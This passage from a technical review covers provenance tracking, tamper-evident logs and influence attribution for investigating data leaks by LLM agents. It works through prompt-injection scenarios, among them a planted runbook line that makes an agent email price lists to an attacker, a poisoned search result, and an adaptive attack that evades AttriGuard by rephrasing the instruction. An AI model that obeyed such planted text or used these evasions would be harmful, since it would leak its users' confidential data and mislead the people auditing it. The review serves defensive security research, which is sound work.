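A link called `wasInformedBy` connects a tool run to the model calls that led to it. The investigator could start from `send_report`, follow that link, and open the prompt the model had received.

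Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model chooses the settings for each layer, and each choice feeds into the next. Their queries trace a bad choice back to the sensor data and forward to every layer it affected. After a leak, a forward query could show whether the agent had also copied the planted line into a saved note or another report. The demonstration shows that the graph supports such queries, but Souza and colleagues did not measure how often the queries lead to the right cause.

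The prompt may also contain too much text to show what led the model to propose the email. By then, it included the user's request, the runbook and both vendor documents. PROV-AGENT links the model's response to the whole prompt, so identifying the line that led to the proposal requires inferring influence inside the model.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested how much a fuller record helps. Their software writes a record whenever the agent reads a page, shortens its history to save space, saves a memory, or acts. Each record identifies the inputs and outputs, with a hash (a short fingerprint of the content) and a label for each. It also includes the responsible person or organisation, any approval and how many times the agent has used it, and the results of any checks.

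They ran 240 test sessions and planted a fault in half of them.

| Record available | Faulty runs in which it identified the exact step at fault |
|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
| Full records without approvals and restored-state details | 65.0% |

Shah and Kathrotia chose the six kinds of fault and also designed the records that would reveal them, so the 98.3% figure does not predict results for real leaks. The results are better evidence of which fields matter. For example, if the software shortened the history and dropped the user's instruction to email only the reviewers, a log of tool calls would not record the loss.

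### Gaps in current systems

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues classify the links in a record by how they came about:

- Instrumented links come from the software that runs the agent, such as the fact that `send_report` received a particular body.
- Inferred links come from a later judgement by a person or a model, such as the conclusion that the planted line caused the email.
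- Declared links come from the agent's own account, such as a statement that the runbook required an archive copy.

Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because an agent may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. They also argue that more detailed logging can't supply the inferred links, because no log records what the agent would have done without the planted line. They advise logging each step, then spending the remaining budget on ways to replay a session with parts removed and on careful human annotation, rather than on recording every token.

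The survey of 71 works finds that current systems each record only part of what an investigator needs. Few formats combine records of tool calls, memory, messages between agents, and changes to outside systems. Memory systems often save a note without recording where it came from or what it later influenced. None of the 25 benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain, so there is no standard way to compare how well two systems would explain the same leak.

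Wang and colleagues also found no reported protection against later edits to the record in any of the systems they compared. This is a serious gap for audits, because the company that runs the agent may have an interest in the result. The gap isn't universal, however, since PRISM has a log designed to reveal tampering. PRISM is not in their comparison, which drew on a collection built by following citations from 15 starting works.

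### Protecting the log from tampering

The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, uses a chain of the form

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ i,\ e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th event and $H$ is the hash function. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar chain that starts from a fixed value, with a program that recomputes the hashes and reports the first mismatch. If somebody changed the recipient in the entry for the attacker's email, the program would find the break at that entry.

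An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every later hash. PRISM therefore adds a secret key to the calculation, so an intruder without the key can't produce valid entries. It also periodically saves reference points, called anchors, for later verification. An anchor gives the most protection if the operator stores a copy where the intruder can't change it.

| Tampering | Does a plain chain reveal it? | Does a chain with a secret key? | Does a chain with an outside anchor? |
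|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing an entry and recomputing all later hashes | No | Yes, unless the intruder has the key | Yes, if the entry came before the anchor |
| Deleting the newest entries | No | No | Yes, if the anchor covers them |

Li timed the verification on a synthetic PRISM log of 200 entries with an anchor every ten. Checking the chain took 2.9 milliseconds on average, and checking both the chain and the anchors took 5.3. With this spacing, up to nine of the newest entries have no anchor yet. Li does not report how often PRISM detects tampering.

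Li describes the log as tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. Verification reveals a change but doesn't prevent it or restore the original entry. PRISM also keeps enforcing its rules when part of the logging fails. This is sensible for blocking, but a leak during such a failure might not be fully recorded.

A hash chain can also preserve a false entry. If the vendor-review agent wrote its own log, a prompt injection could make it record that the user had supplied the attacker's address. The software that runs the tools should therefore create the entries. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), that software issues a signed receipt for each tool call, covering the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A checker can then find made-up or missing calls in the model's account.

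Attackers can also plant false claims in the data about where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line caused a simple provenance check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to tie each result to the call that produced it and ignore any claims in the text about its source.

Investigators need reliable times because they have to compare records from several systems. If somebody edited the runbook after the agent read it, that edit can't have caused the email. AWS records event times to the nanosecond, but if the wiki's clock is five minutes off, that precision doesn't settle whether the edit or the read came first. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's developers tell operators to provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage themselves, because the open-source interpreter is only for testing the language.

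The agent must not be able to write to that storage. Shah and Kathrotia also keep the log separate from the session history, because restoring an earlier version of the session would otherwise erase the evidence of what the agent had done. Their design doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the log. Publishing hashes outside the company helps, at least for entries that existed before the hashes were published. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that can publish its hashes on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, the system detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, as well as attempts to create a second version of the history.

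### Storage, retention and private data

The records are small. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, and most kinds added 12 to 22 microseconds of delay. At that size, an agent run with 1,000 records would take up about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would take up about half a terabyte. The documents and messages need additional space. If an agent works from screenshots, archiving them for one run of that length can take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes.

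A more serious problem is that the log contains the data the defence is meant to protect. A full event log of the vendor review has the pricing terms in the results of `read_document` and again in the email. If the log also stores every prompt, it may contain another copy for each time the software sent the documents to the model. An intruder who can read the log can steal the prices without tricking the agent.

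The operator could store hashes instead of the text, but a plain hash does little to hide a short value. For example, a computer can quickly try all one million six-digit numbers. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashes with a secret key for identifiers, and encrypted or access-controlled storage for any full text that investigators will need.

Storing only hashes also limits what an investigator can learn. A hash can confirm that the agent read a particular version of the runbook, but if the attacker has since removed the planted line and nobody kept the old version, the investigator can't recover that line.

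The retention period involves a similar trade-off. The procurement team reviews its vendors every quarter, so if the company deletes logs after 30 days, they will be gone before the next review gives anyone a reason to look at the runbook. Agents that save memories need even longer retention periods. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a company should keep the messages behind a memory for as long as the memory exists.

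Deleting old contents need not break a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash covers a fingerprint of the contents instead of the encrypted contents, so the system can erase the contents when the retention period ends and keep the row. An auditor could still verify that the agent had asked to send an email and that the system had allowed it, but could no longer read the email.

Privacy rules may also prevent an investigator from reading session records. According to Databricks' documentation for its hosted version of Omnigent, each session is private until its owner shares it, and administrators don't have blanket access. This protects employees' conversations, but a company that suspected a session's owner would need evidence from another source.

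### From a document to a person

Even with a complete record of the vendor-review session, an investigator can trace the leak only to a line in a wiki page. The wiki's edit history may identify the account that added the line. But as Sinha and Zaharia point out, the attacker could have used a stolen password, in which case the account's owner is another victim. To connect the edit to a person, the investigator would need login records or other evidence from outside the agent.

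The user is much easier to identify from agent logs. Databricks shows the work email address of each message's author. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has a policy for detecting rogue agents that requires operators to identify the person an agent is acting for. The policy records that person's identity "for attribution only" and doesn't use it for detection. In the vendor review, that person is the procurement employee who made an honest request, so treating the name in the log as the culprit's would mean accusing the wrong person.

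Finding the person who planted the line would not settle who is responsible for the leak, because somebody also allowed vendors to edit the runbook, and in this example the operator set the threshold too high to stop the email. Shah and Kathrotia separate the technical question of which step failed from the legal and organisational question of who should answer for it.

Identifying the owner is harder when the agent comes from outside the company, as in the WorkOS breach. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national identity system that links each agent to a verified legal owner. It splits the information between two public agencies, and anyone who wants to identify the owner must legally compel both to disclose it.

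## Can an investigator trace influence through the language model?

A log of the vendor-review session can show which documents the model had read before it proposed the email to the attacker, but not which of them led it to do so. Labels don't reveal this either, because the safe rule is to count each email as derived from everything the model has read. This rule works for blocking leaks, but if the agent has read ten documents, an investigator gets the same ten names for every email.

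### The same problem in ordinary forensics

Investigators of computer break-ins had this problem long before AI agents existed. Since the early 2000s, they have been able to trace a suspicious file back through the operating system's log to the program that wrote it and to what that program had read. Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2017) describe the usual assumption that anything a program writes depends on everything it read earlier. This does little harm for a program that runs for a few seconds, but a browser that has been open all day has read hundreds of pages, and any file it saves appears to depend on all of them. Security researchers call this dependence explosion.

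*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) gives an example in which a user visits 11 websites and views 14 emails in 29 minutes. The user clicks a malicious link in one of the emails, and the browser downloads a program that gives an attacker access to the computer. An administrator later finds the program running and traces it to the browser, which has 225 network connections in the graph, only one of them malicious. Choosing the connection closest in time to the download gives the wrong answer (Google), because the browser saves files after a delay and 21 harmless connections are active in between.

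Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, splits a program's run into units that each handle one input, such as one page request. Long-running programs usually process inputs in a loop, and all 94 programs the researchers examined had one. BEEP therefore logs where each pass begins and ends, and when data moves from one pass to another. In the browser example, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 links to 23. Across three case studies, its graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than the standard ones, and it slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

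Agents can use the same idea, with each call to the language model as a unit. Text that the model did not receive in a call can't have directly influenced the output of that call. If the vendor-review agent summarised each vendor document in a separate call, an investigator could trace a sentence in a summary to one document. The isolated models in FIDES and CaMeL create such units as a side effect.

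An investigator can't split the work into units smaller than a single model call. A browser handles its pages one at a time, in a loop that can be logged, but a model processes its whole context together, so a call has no such loop.

*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of operating-system forensics, concludes that clever algorithms can only reduce dependence explosion, and that the fundamental solution is to collect finer-grained data. Dependence explosion remains unsolved in operating-system forensics too. In *MINOS* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues used a team of language-model agents to guide the backward search. On average, it found 92% of the events in an attack, but about a third of the events it returned were unrelated. For an agent, finer-grained data has to come from inside the model or from experiments on it.

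### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, which audits the record of a session after the agent has acted. The operator lists which tools count as sources and which as sinks. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint searches the call for content from each source. If it finds none from a given source, it assesses whether the agent would have made the call without that source.

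NeuroTaint uses a graph with one node per tool call. Each node stores the call's arguments, labels and session, and each link stores a label, the type of evidence and a confidence score. When the agent saves a note to memory, NeuroTaint saves the note's labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the note. A restored label makes the old source a possible source for the next sink call again, but doesn't count as a finding.

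The content search consists of four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. NeuroTaint adds a unique random code to the source's text as the agent reads it, then looks for the code in the sink call.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more is a match.
3. It converts each text into a vector, using a small model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. This can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.
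4. It repeats the third test on a few sentences of the source at a time, because one hidden paragraph has little effect on the vector for a long web page.

The third test measures the angle between the source's vector $u$ and the sink's vector $v$:

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \geq 0.60$$

For text retrieved from memory, the threshold rises to 0.85.

If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the suspected source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and gives a language model both versions of the history. The model judges whether the agent would still have made the call in the second version. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

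Three cases show the different kinds of influence. In the first, a research agent reads a web page that contains a confidential patient note and a hidden instruction to rewrite the note in polished language and include it in the agent's memo. The memo describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment in new words. A search for copied text finds nothing, but the comparison by meaning links the memo to the page.

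In the second case, an agent searches the web for material that it would normally pass to a code-execution tool. A poisoned search result, presented as a compliance update, says that all results must first go to an outside address, and the agent sends them there. *Ghost in the Agent* claims that such attacks leave no trace in the data and uses this case to show why the counterfactual test is necessary. But the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the agent's call, so an ordinary text search would have connected them. The planted line that makes the vendor-review agent attach price lists to its thank-you emails is a better example, because nothing from that line appears in the emails.

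The third case spans two sessions. On day 1, an agent saves a note containing a confidential forecast of $84.6 million in project revenue. On day 4, it retrieves the note and uses the figure in a report. NeuroTaint can connect the report to the original document because it saved the label with the note. An investigator who started using NeuroTaint on day 4 would have no label to restore.

### Results on TaintBench

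The researchers built their own benchmark, TaintBench, because they knew of no existing one that labels which source influenced which sink. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 frameworks (software kits for building agents). In half of them, content from a source is meant to reach or influence a sink. The other half contain a source and a sink with no such connection. The researchers ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, and counted a scenario as flagged if the detector flagged it in at least three runs.

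| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences flagged, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Unconnected scenarios flagged, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real influences flagged) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of the two) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 cases of influence across sessions or agents, while FIDES found 5. It found 37 of the 40 cases in which a source affected only the agent's decision, compared with 17 for FIDES. NeuroTaint's audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit.

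The comparison with FIDES is much weaker evidence than it looks. Flagging all 400 scenarios would give an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than FIDES's score. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the frameworks. Its label rule should flag almost any sink call that follows an untrusted read in the same session, so a faithful version should have had high recall and poor precision. Influence across sessions explains only 25 of its 92 misses. The tested version probably did not track labels the way Costa and colleagues' agent does.

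The two systems also have different purposes. FIDES is designed to stop leaks before they happen, so it treats any path from an untrusted source to a sink as a reason for caution. TaintBench counts that caution as an error when the source had no effect. *Ghost in the Agent* describes the two systems as complementary.

NeuroTaint's own score is probably somewhat too high as well, because the researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence it looks for. One group of scenarios even tests whether a unique code reaches the sink. They did fix the labels before comparing the detectors, and two researchers reviewed every scenario template. But the researchers also raised the threshold for matching by meaning to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If this means that the unconnected scenarios ran with a stricter threshold than the others, NeuroTaint's settings depended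 on the right answer, and its number of false alarms is too low.

Most of those false alarms came from scenarios in which the output is on the same topic as a source but doesn't come from it. TaintBench has 14 such scenarios, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all of them, compared with only 2 of the other 186 unconnected scenarios. This is the most important result for an investigator, who will normally face such cases because the documents an agent reads for one task are usually about the same subject. If half of the 200 unconnected scenarios had been of this kind, with the same error rates, NeuroTaint's precision would have been about 0.65.

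With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. TaintBench labels a scenario by what is meant to happen, so if a stronger model ignores the planted instruction, the scenario still counts as an influence that NeuroTaint missed. The study can't separate these cases from real misses, so the lower recall doesn't necessarily mean that NeuroTaint missed more.

NeuroTaint had almost no advantage over FIDES on two benchmarks built by others. Its F1 on the basic version of InjecAgent was 0.994, against 0.993 for FIDES, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, not influence, so these scores neither confirm nor refute the TaintBench result. The evidence that NeuroTaint can identify the right source therefore comes from one benchmark, built by its own developers.

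### Replaying a tool call

NeuroTaint uses a judge to predict what the agent would have done. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the agent again before each tool call goes ahead. It gives the agent the same request and record of past actions, but rewrites everything the agent has read from outside to keep the facts and weaken the instructions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a remark that the document calls for one to be sent. If the agent proposes an equivalent call again, AttriGuard allows the original call. Otherwise, it blocks the call and warns the agent that it may have read an injection.

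The quantity that AttriGuard tries to estimate is the control effect of the outside content on a call $c$:

$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ the probability if the text supplied only facts. If a planted line raised the probability from 1% to 50%, the control effect would be $\log 50$, or about 3.9. These probabilities aren't available for commercial models, so AttriGuard runs a single replay and checks whether the call appears.

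AttriGuard rewrites the content instead of deleting it because legitimate calls also depend on what the agent has read. Without the runbook, the vendor-review agent couldn't send even the honest report. AttriGuard also keeps the past actions fixed, because otherwise small differences early in the replay would grow until the two runs were no longer comparable.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard attacks to 0% with all four models tested. Without it, the two most effective attacks succeeded about 33% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With AttriGuard, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on that model but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3 70B. Runs with AttriGuard took about three times as long as undefended runs.

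He and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see AttriGuard's decisions and revise the hostile text up to 200 times. This attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini (6.56%) and 6 of 61 on Llama (9.84%), while success rates against the other defences ranged from 25% to 82%. The goal of every successful attack was to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker could drop the instruction and just mention that the site had more information. Visiting it then looked like a sensible step towards the user's goal, so the agent also proposed it in the replay.

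This limitation is serious for the vendor-review agent. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets an outside document fully determine the action, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". A request to follow the runbook is close to such a case. After the rewriting, the planted line would state that a copy of the summary should go to the archive, and an agent following the runbook might well send it. AttriGuard would then attribute the email to the user's request.

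AttriGuard also doesn't identify the document responsible, because it rewrites all the outside content at once. An investigator could adapt the method by weakening one document at a time, which would take at least one replay per document.

### Looking inside the model

The finer-grained data could also come from the model's internal calculations. For each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, a language model gives every earlier token in its context an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the model's representation of the new one. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to find the passages that led to an output that somebody has already identified as malicious.

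Simply averaging the weights over a passage works poorly because most tokens carry little information. AttnTrace therefore scores a passage $C$ by its five tokens with the most attention:

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i \in \text{top five tokens of } C} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the average attention that the output pays to token $i$.

Tracing is also difficult because passages share a fixed amount of attention. The weights add up to 1, so if $m$ tokens draw equal attention from the output, none can receive more than $1/m$. An attacker who plants five copies of an instruction therefore makes each copy less conspicuous. AttnTrace deals with this by scoring a random 40% of the passages and repeating the process 30 times. Many of these samples contain only one or two copies, which then stand out more.

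Wang and colleagues compared this with several alternatives, including *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier method that repeatedly changes the context and measures the effect on the output. In the first test in the table, they planted a malicious instruction five times in contexts averaging about 11,000 words. In the second, they planted five false texts in a database from which the software retrieved 50 texts for each question. In both tests, each method had to identify the five passages most responsible for the output.

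| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |

Most companies can't read the attention weights of the commercial models they use. AttnTrace can instead feed the context and output to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and read its attention weights. These reflect how Llama relates the output to the context, which may differ from how the original model produced it. In tests where GPT-5 had followed a planted instruction, the five passages AttnTrace selected still included 92% of the malicious ones. Removing those five passages reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

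In a more realistic example, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to review an 18,350-word academic paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. In 36 seconds, AttnTrace gave its highest score to the passage with the instruction.

AttnTrace ranks passages, so it would return five of them even if an agent had leaked data because its user asked it to. Most of the tests involved answers to questions, not tool calls. The researchers report high precision and recall for one healthcare agent with malicious entries in its memory, but there is little evidence of how well AttnTrace works on agents that call tools.

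### Randomness

A counterfactual test assumes that the agent would behave the same way again if nothing had changed, but models vary from run to run. He et al. set randomness to zero and still found differences, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different machines or model versions. The effect was largest in travel tasks, which needed up to 18 tool calls. AttriGuard lowered Llama's completion rate on these tasks by roughly 20 percentage points, apparently because the replay often didn't match the original run even without an attack.

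Suppose an investigator removes the planted line from the runbook, runs the vendor review again, and sees no email to the attacker. If the agent would send that email half the time even without the line, a single replay would still show no email half the time. Ten replays with no email are much stronger evidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be 1 in 1,024. Even after ten such replays, the agent could still plausibly send the email in as many as 26% of runs without the line.

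The investigator should also run the unchanged version several times. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs in which the agent sends the email with the line present, and $p_0$ the share without it. If the line never prevents an email that the agent would otherwise have sent, the share of the emails that depended on the line is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, this is 80%. The line would probably have caused the leak, but one in five such leaks would have happened without it, and an investigator cannot tell from any number of replays whether the actual leak was one of those.

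### Several causes at once

Suppose the attacker had put the same instruction in the runbook and in a vendor document, and either copy was enough to make the agent send the email. If the investigator removes either copy alone, the agent still sends the email because of the other. An investigator who tests one source at a time would therefore wrongly rule out both. This is why removing one passage at a time did so badly in the AttnTrace comparison, where each planted text could produce the output by itself.

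Keeping only one source at a time solves this problem but misses sources that influence the agent only in combination. If the agent reads an instruction in the runbook to send a copy to "the archive" and finds the archive's address in a vendor document, it needs both sources to send the copy.

| Test | Either source is enough | Both sources are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one source | Email still goes, so the test finds neither | Email stops, so the test finds both |
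| Keep one source | Email still goes, so the test finds both | Email stops, so the test finds neither |

Running both tests covers these two simple situations, but covering every combination of ten documents would take 1,024 versions, each run several times. NeuroTaint removes sources only one at a time, so its counterfactual test would miss duplicated instructions. TaintBench has no group of scenarios that tests for this. AttnTrace handles both situations better. When two texts had to work together, the five passages it selected included at least 98% of the malicious ones.

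### Does a counterfactual answer count as evidence?

How reliably an investigator can trace influence depends on the method, and asking the agent why it acted is the least reliable one. He et al. point out that a hijacked model can make up a justification for its actions. In the AttnTrace tests, a small model usually cited the wrong passages when attackers had planted instructions.

NeuroTaint's judge is a separate model, which helps, but it still only predicts what the agent would do. One example in *Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint as querying the agent again, but the prompt printed in the paper has a judge predict the agent's behaviour. The judge also gives its own confidence score, which the researchers say is not a calibrated probability. It reads the original history, including the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to influence its verdict. An investigator can use the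 judge's answer to decide where to look next, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

An actual replay is stronger evidence because it tests the agent's behaviour directly. But it requires the same model, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn by the time somebody notices the leak. Using "No relevant information found" as the replacement text removes the attacker's instruction but also information the agent needed for its legitimate task, and the agent may behave differently because that information is missing.

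The test can also find too many causes. The agent would not have emailed the attacker without the runbook, but it would not have done so without the user's request either. Replacing the whole runbook would also stop the legitimate report. Removing only the planted line is more informative, because the report should still reach the reviewers and only the copy to the attacker should disappear. The investigator has to suspect that line first, and a ranking like AttnTrace's can help find it. If the wiki's edit history then shows that somebody added the line shortly before the review, the investigator has evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

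### Why these methods mostly run afterwards

One reason is time. TracLLM took more than six minutes per output in the test with planted instructions, and removing sources one by one takes longer as the agent reads more. AttriGuard can run before each call because it only checks whether outside content as a whole drove the call, which takes one replay.

Errors also matter more when the software has to decide by itself. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16 of TaintBench's 200 unconnected scenarios, or 8%. At that rate, using it to block actions would stop about 800 of every 10,000 legitimate sessions. It also missed 13 real influences, and each miss could allow a leak that can't be undone. After a leak, the investigator already knows which email to examine, so a false lead wastes some time. If one method misses the source, the investigator can try another on the same records.

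## Can scores and provenance be combined?

Risk scores and provenance labels miss different leaks, so an operator may gain from using both. The operator can combine them in at least four ways: run the two rules side by side, base the number of points on the data's origin, measure the budget in a unit such as bits, or check provenance alongside a ledger of past actions.

### Two rules side by side

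The simplest arrangement is to check every outgoing action against both the score rule and the provenance rule, and block it if either rule is broken. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could do this if its loop also kept the labelled history and the list of past actions. They consider the extension straightforward, but the policies they discuss depend only on the latest action.

The table shows how a limit of 500 records a day and a reader check apply to the agent that shares customer records with an outside support firm.

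| Transfer | Record limit | Reader check | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record to the support firm | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 10,000 records to the support firm | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| One record to a stranger | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| 400 records to an employee of the firm who plans to sell them | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Suppose the two rules wrongly block shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of honest actions and miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of leaks. If a single denial is enough to block an action, the combined shares $f$ and $m$ satisfy

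$$\max(f_1, f_2) \leq f \leq f_1 + f_2 \qquad\qquad m \leq \min(m_1, m_2)$$

For example, if one rule blocks 10% of honest emails and the other blocks 1%, together they block between 10% and 11%. If one misses 20% of leaks and the other misses 50%, together they miss at most 20%, or 10% if their misses are independent. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker who knows both rules will look for a leak that both miss, such as the 400 records.

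Omnigent already combines policies in this way. Sinha and Zaharia, in *Permission isn't purpose*, recommend pairing the session risk score with a rule based on the session's declared purpose. Their example agent checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. It also has a tool, needed for other jobs, that grants people access to tables. An attacker writes a note in one field of the table asking the agent to give an outside "auditor" access. Without the purpose rule, the agent granted the access and logged it as routine audit activity. With the rule, Omnigent allowed the read, asked a person to approve the dashboard post and denied the grant.

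The purpose rule would not stop the vendor-review leak, because sending a report is part of that agent's purpose. The risk score would stop that leak, but it would miss the access grant if it were applied only to `send_report`. The two rules therefore cover different attacks, although Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate them only separately.

Running rules side by side can't remove a false block. If the vendor-review agent reads two public brochures, Omnigent's score still blocks the email even when a label check would allow it. Running the rules together also adds little to attribution unless the software logs each rule's decision, since a single "deny" doesn't show which rule caused it or why.

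### Letting the origin set the score

A score can also account for where data came from. For example, an operator can give public brochures no points. The security tool grith, which supervises the programs an agent runs, does a coarse version of this. It records that a session has touched a sensitive file, without reading its contents, and adds points to later outgoing calls. grith's *Taint tracking* calls this "provenance at the path level".

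| Outgoing call | After reading a private key | After reading a `.env` file or cloud credentials | After reading another sensitive file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request that sends data | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Web request that only fetches data | 5.0 | 3.0 | None |
| Direct network connection | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Suppose an agent reads a `.env` file, where programs often keep passwords, and sends data to a website twenty seconds later. The request gets 4.0 points from the table, and a separate rule for this exact sequence adds 5.0, for a total of 9.0. If the agent had not read the file, the request would get none of these points. A score of 3.0 is meant to leave the decision to a person, while a denial requires further signals, such as an unknown destination.

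The mark on the session expires after an hour. If the table gives a request no points but the agent has read a sensitive file in the past 30 seconds, grith adds 1.5 points, which is not enough by itself to hold the request for approval.

An earlier version of grith added 3.0 points for every program the agent launched after a sensitive read. This penalised software builds, which can launch a compiler a thousand times. By default, grith now adds these points only if there is some evidence that the program could send the sensitive data out, such as a command that names the file. This reduces false blocks by requiring a link between the data and the action, as a provenance graph does.

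A file's path is a weak guide to its contents. An empty credentials file marks the session as a full one does. grith assigns its highest level to any sensitive path containing "shadow", the name of the Linux password file, so a web designer's `box-shadow.css` might also get that level. In the vendor review, the price lists would get no mark unless the operator had added their location to the list of sensitive sources. They would then get the lowest level, and sending data would score 3.0 whether it went to the reviewers or the attacker. Another filter would have to distinguish the two destinations.

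grith's documentation also lists leaks that taint tracking misses, including a secret that the model has summarised in prose, and leaves those to filters that search outgoing text. For attribution, a mark that names a file is more useful than 60 points, but the operator needs a separate log because the mark disappears after an hour.

### Scoring a graph of linked events

Systems that protect ordinary computers combined provenance with scores years before agents became common. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) builds a graph of how information moves between programs, files and network connections, and searches it for signs of seven stages of a break-in, from the first compromise to the removal of traces. Most later steps count only if information flowed to them from an earlier suspicious step. Unrelated activity therefore adds nothing to the score, whereas it can raise Omnigent's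 session score.

HOLMES gives each linked group of events the score

$$\prod_{i=1}^{7} S_i^{w_i}$$

where $S_i$ is 2, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the worst event found in stage $i$, or 1 if there is none. The weights $w_i$ rise from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. Because only the worst event in each stage counts, a hundred similar file reads score the same as one. Progress to a new stage multiplies the score.

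The researchers tested HOLMES on nine staged attacks. The lowest attack score was 608, for an incomplete attack that did no harm, and a full attack that began with a malicious website scored 1,163,881. The highest score for benign activity was 338. Any threshold between 338 and 608 would have separated the attacks from the benign activity, but identifying that range required seeing the scores first.

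A two-week live test was harder because the researchers set the threshold at 1,378 in advance. They observed no missed attacks, but administrators who logged in from unfamiliar addresses triggered some false alarms. Another two weeks of harmless activity produced no false alarms. The incomplete attack from the earlier test scored 608, so it would not have reached the live threshold.

Each HOLMES alarm comes with a graph of the linked events, which helps with attribution. For one attack, HOLMES reduced 10 million log records to a graph of 16 nodes. However, it must log activity across the operating system and keep the full graph in memory. It also treats a program as one unit, so it would link everything the vendor-review agent reads to everything the agent later sends.

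*Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, 2020) describes MORSE, a system that attaches scores to the data itself. Each file and program has one score for integrity and another for confidentiality, both from 0 to 1. An integrity score below 0.5 means suspicious, and a confidentiality score below 0.5 means secret. When a program that MORSE classifies as harmless writes a file, the file's scores are 0.2 higher than the program's. If three harmless programs in turn pass along data from a hostile download with an integrity score of 0, the files they write score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the last file no longer counts as suspicious.

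The number also rises with time. If a harmless program has an integrity of $v_0$ below 0.75 after reading suspicious data, its integrity $t$ seconds later is

$$v(t) = 0.75 - (0.75 - v_0) \times 0.5^{\,t/0.25}$$

MORSE assumes that an attack on a harmless program either works almost immediately or fails. In tests on staged attacks, weakening the tags cut the number of alarms by a factor of 11.4 and shrank the graphs shown to investigators by a factor of about 35. The researchers found no missed attacks at the chosen settings.

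An attacker could abuse this by adding delays or making extra copies, so MORSE doesn't weaken tags for programs it classifies as suspicious. Harmless programs, such as a chain of backup jobs, could still make the copies for the attacker.

These assumptions suit ordinary software much better than language models. An integrity of 0 rises above 0.5 after about 0.4 seconds, and an agent could easily take longer than that to read the runbook and call `send_report`. A model can also carry a planted instruction from one summary to the next, so a new copy doesn't require a new exploit. Weakening confidentiality tags is even riskier, because a price list is just as secret after it has been copied three times.

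### Budgets measured in information

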